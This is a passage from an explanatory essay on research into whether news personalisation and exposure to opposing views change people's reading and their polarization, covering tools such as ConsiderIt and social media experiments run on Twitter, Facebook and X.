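Munson and colleagues measured whether Balancer changed what people read, but not whether it changed their views. Yet the main reasons to expose people to opposing views concern what happens afterwards, such as whether they drop a false belief or accept that their side lost. In 2011, Resnick and his co-authors were mostly concerned with getting challenging items in front of readers, but by 2013 they accepted that this would not be enough.

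### Personalisation as a remedy

Sunstein expected personalised news to divide the public. Garrett and Resnick argued that it could do the opposite. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Online audiences are not yet very divided, as Gentzkow and Shapiro had found.
2. People want support for their views more than they want to avoid disagreement.
3. In many situations, hearing the other side is desirable.
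4. Designers can therefore build tools that encourage more varied reading, and both users and society will be better off.

Garrett and Resnick knew that personalisation could also keep readers from seeing opposing views. Digg had begun to offer each reader a stream of only the articles her chosen friends had voted for, so a reader with like-minded friends might never see a challenging one. But a personalised site, unlike a single front page, can also pick out good challenging articles for each reader. The same article can challenge one reader and agree with another, so a site has to know something about a reader before it can choose well for her.

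They proposed two kinds of remedy. One was to make useful or intriguing challenges to people's views easier to find. For example, someone who expects to argue with her brother-in-law about a tax has a practical reason to look for the best case for his side. The other was to nudge people by creating settings that bring out the benefits of diversity.

Garrett and Resnick had data on the first two premises, which are about what people read. The claim that society will be better off needs different evidence, because it depends on how challenging items affect the people who read them.

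### What the 2013 panel conceded

In February 2013, Resnick moderated a panel on filter bubbles at a computing conference in San Antonio. The panellists were Garrett, Munson, University of Washington computer scientist Travis Kriplean, and Natalie Jomini Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin who had written a book on partisan selective exposure.

Resnick and colleagues' proposals for news aggregators included setting a higher quality bar for challenging stories and grouping articles about the same event, as NewsCube did. These proposals change what a reader sees, but the researchers also pointed out that people can be as biased in how they process information as in how they choose it. A reader who reads an opposing column looking for mistakes may finish it with more objections than she had before. They cited research in which challenging information made people's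 attitudes more polarized, and concluded that a complete solution needs "something more than exposure to alternative views".

They did not think this made the problem hopeless. Other research had found that the same people argue like partisans in some contexts and deliberate in others, and a website's design is part of the context. Stroud was working on interactive polls that newsrooms could use to get readers to engage with other perspectives. The panel paper also described three existing tools meant to make people listen.

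### Tools for listening

Kriplean, Michael Toomim and colleagues made Reflect, which adds a box beside each comment on a web page where other readers can briefly restate the commenter's point in their own words. Later readers see both the comment and the restatements. Restating a comment is hard to do without working out what it means, although someone could still write a caricature.

Opinion Space, by Faridani, Bitton and colleagues, shows each comment as a dot on a two-dimensional map, placed according to its writer's answers to a short questionnaire about values. Readers rate how much they agree with each comment and how much they respect it, so they can respect an argument they reject. When people whose values differ from those of the writer respect or agree with a comment, its dot grows.

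The third tool, ConsiderIt, has the most evidence behind it. Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues describe it in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt* as a website that asks people to list the pros and cons of a proposal. A user moves a slider to show how strongly she supports or opposes the proposal. She then sees an empty list, with four pros and four cons from other users in the margins. She can copy any of these into her list or write her own, which then become available to everyone else. A list with nothing on one side looks unfinished, and the designers hoped this would prompt people to fill the gap. She uses a second slider to show whether she has changed her mind. Finally, she sees a bar chart of everyone's positions and can click on a bar to see which points mattered most to, say, strong opponents.

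ConsiderIt ranks points partly by how widely they appeal. It sorts users into seven groups, from strong support to strong opposition. For each group s, it calculates a(s), the share of users shown the point who copied it, and then divides by the total over all groups to get p(s):

p(s) = a(s) / [a(1) + … + a(7)]

diverse appeal = −Σ p(s) × log₇ p(s)

The result is 1 if all seven groups copied the point at the same rate and 0 if only one group copied it. A point that appeals equally to two groups and to nobody else scores about 0.36, whether those groups are strong supporters and strong opponents or strong and moderate supporters, because the formula doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. The final ranking gives equal weight to this score, the number of people who copied the point, and the share of viewers who copied it.

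Sidelines produces diversity by giving each group of voters something it likes, even if everyone else dislikes it. ConsiderIt and Opinion Space instead promote items that win approval from people who disagree with each other, so a strong argument that only one side accepts does well under Sidelines but poorly in these two systems.

### The Living Voters Guide

For about five weeks before the November 2010 election, Kriplean and colleagues ran ConsiderIt as the Living Voters Guide, a public website about nine Washington State ballot measures, including a proposed state income tax on high earners. About 8,800 people visited the site, and 468 registered and took a position on at least one measure.

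The more effort an activity took, the less often people did it for both sides of a measure. In *Facilitating Encounters with Political Difference*, Freelon, Kriplean and colleagues (2011) report that when registered users asked to see more points, they asked for both pros and cons 68 percent of the time. Of the 678 lists with at least one point, 41 percent had both a pro and a con. When users wrote points themselves, they wrote one against their final position only 13 percent of the time.

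Users also copied points written by their opponents, in about a third of the 599 lists where both the user and the author of a copied point had taken a side. But the site did not show authors' positions, so people may not have known that they were agreeing with an opponent. In a small laboratory study, participants found it hard to tell which claims to trust and wanted to know more about who had written them. Kriplean and colleagues noted that political labels might help readers judge a claim, but might also stop them from considering it. They recommended letting users fill in personal profiles without drawing attention to political affiliation.

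The site had no version without the pro/con list, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the list made people more balanced. The visitors had chosen to use a voters' guide, and their positions on two of the most partisan measures were more liberal than the state's vote.

Slider movements give some evidence of whether people changed their minds. In 38 percent of the positions with recorded slider movements, users moved a slider both before and after they started adding points. Nearly half of these users shifted by at least one step on the seven-step scale. Of those who shifted, 57 percent became more committed to the side they already favoured, 30 percent became more moderate, and 13 percent changed sides. Becoming more certain after considering both sides can be reasonable, especially for someone who started out unsure. But a tool can therefore get people to deliberate and still leave them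 further apart.

### Experiments on what exposure does

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) later tested the effects of exposure directly in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and other groups on the opposing side. Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale.

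Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points compared with those who didn't. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, indistinguishable from no change. Bail and colleagues estimate a larger effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who paid full attention, and say that the effect grew with compliance. But the larger estimate was calculated by attributing roughly the same overall effect to only the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets, so it would be larger even if attention made no difference.

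The researchers could not identify why Republicans reacted this way. Politicians and commentators tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, so people might have responded better to less prominent opponents. The accounts also showed participants more politics in general, which could have had an effect of its own.

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, got a more encouraging result with news outlets on Facebook. In early 2018, 37,494 American users completed a survey and were then randomly divided into three equal groups. One group was invited to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, another to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and the third received no invitation. Nobody was paid to subscribe. Levy reports that 48 percent of people offered opposing outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 59 percent of people offered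 like-minded ones. This supports Garrett and Resnick's premise that disagreement puts people off only weakly.

About two months later, 17,635 participants took a second survey. It measured affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Levy asked five questions, including how participants felt about the parties and how they would feel if a son or daughter married someone from the other party. Affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered agreeable ones. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.06.

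The offer narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 0.58 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is small, since national surveys suggest that this gap grew by between 4 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016. Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed people's political opinions.

Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from agreeable ones, even after they had subscribed. This is evidence for Pariser's filter bubble, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the Reuters Institute's conclusion that social media makes news diets slightly more varied. Facebook could hold back many opposing posts and still show people more of them than they would have sought out on their own.

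The largest of these experiments to measure attitudes reduced what people saw from like-minded sources instead of adding opposing outlets. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to run it during the 2020 presidential election. Stroud, from the 2013 panel, co-led the wider project, and Freelon was also a co-author. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of the 23,377 participants. These sources made up 36 percent of what the treated users saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group.

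The change had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization and opinions on issues. The eight also included views on election misconduct and respect for election norms, measured in the weeks after the vote, which bear on Resnick's argument that exposure might help people accept losing. The study doesn't fully test that argument, though, because a feed with fewer like-minded posts may not teach people how many of their fellow citizens disagree with them.

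### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Policy opinions | Feelings toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2017 | More posts from opposing politicians, commentators and organisations | Republicans slightly more conservative, Democrats unchanged | Not reported |
| Facebook, 2018 | Offer of opposing or agreeable news outlets | No detectable effect | Slightly less hostile with opposing outlets |
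| Facebook, 2020 | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |

The Twitter and Facebook subscription experiments seem to contradict each other mainly because people describe both as studies of "polarization". *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) points out that they define the term differently. A Republican could become more conservative on taxes and still come to dislike Democrats a little less, which would be consistent with both results.

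The messages also came from different kinds of sources. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. One plausible explanation for the different results is that a news report gives a reader less to resent than a politician attacking her party. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of source, and the experiments also differed in platform and in whether participants were paid to follow an account.

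The 2020 experiment is a weaker test of exposure to opposing views than its size suggests. When Facebook showed people less like-minded content, it mostly replaced it with content from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed. Content from opposing sources rose only from 21 to 28 percent of what people saw, and most of that was probably not about politics, since political posts made up about 7 percent of a typical user's feed. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, so an effect as small as Levy's is still possible. However, they say their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of only 0.019.

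Another possibility is that three months is too short. Interviewed by Grossmann (2023) for *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the co-author Andy Guess noted that some participants had been using Facebook for more than a decade, and that people get much of their information elsewhere. He also described a related experiment in which removing reshared posts from people's feeds made them worse at recognising recent news events. Reshares included some unreliable content, but also most of the political news that people saw. Removing unreliable content from a feed can therefore also leave people less informed, which matters for the argument that exposure corrects false beliefs.

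### Reducing hostility

A feed can also change in tone while its political balance stays the same. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as polarizing if it had at least four of these features.

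After three days without changes, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed, cutting the treatment group's exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, with 529 people, it added polarizing posts that matched the participant's own politics, raising the treatment group's exposure by 23 percent. Control groups in both experiments kept their normal feeds.

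People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals are wide and come close to zero, but feelings moved in opposite directions in the two separate experiments, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

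This may help explain why the 2020 Facebook experiment found no effect. Reducing like-minded content barely changed how much hostility people saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of their feeds, about one fewer a day. On X, the extension moved down a median of 22 polarizing posts per person per day. The two teams defined hostile content differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

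In the second experiment on X, the posts that made people colder toward the other party came from their own side. This also suggests a change to the 2013 panel's idea of a higher quality bar for challenging stories, because an aggregator designed to reduce hostility would need a standard for agreeable items too.

Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. Participants who saw fewer polarizing posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference did not appear in the final survey. The researchers also found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. A platform might be able to show fewer polarizing posts without losing many users, although a larger study could still find a small drop in use.
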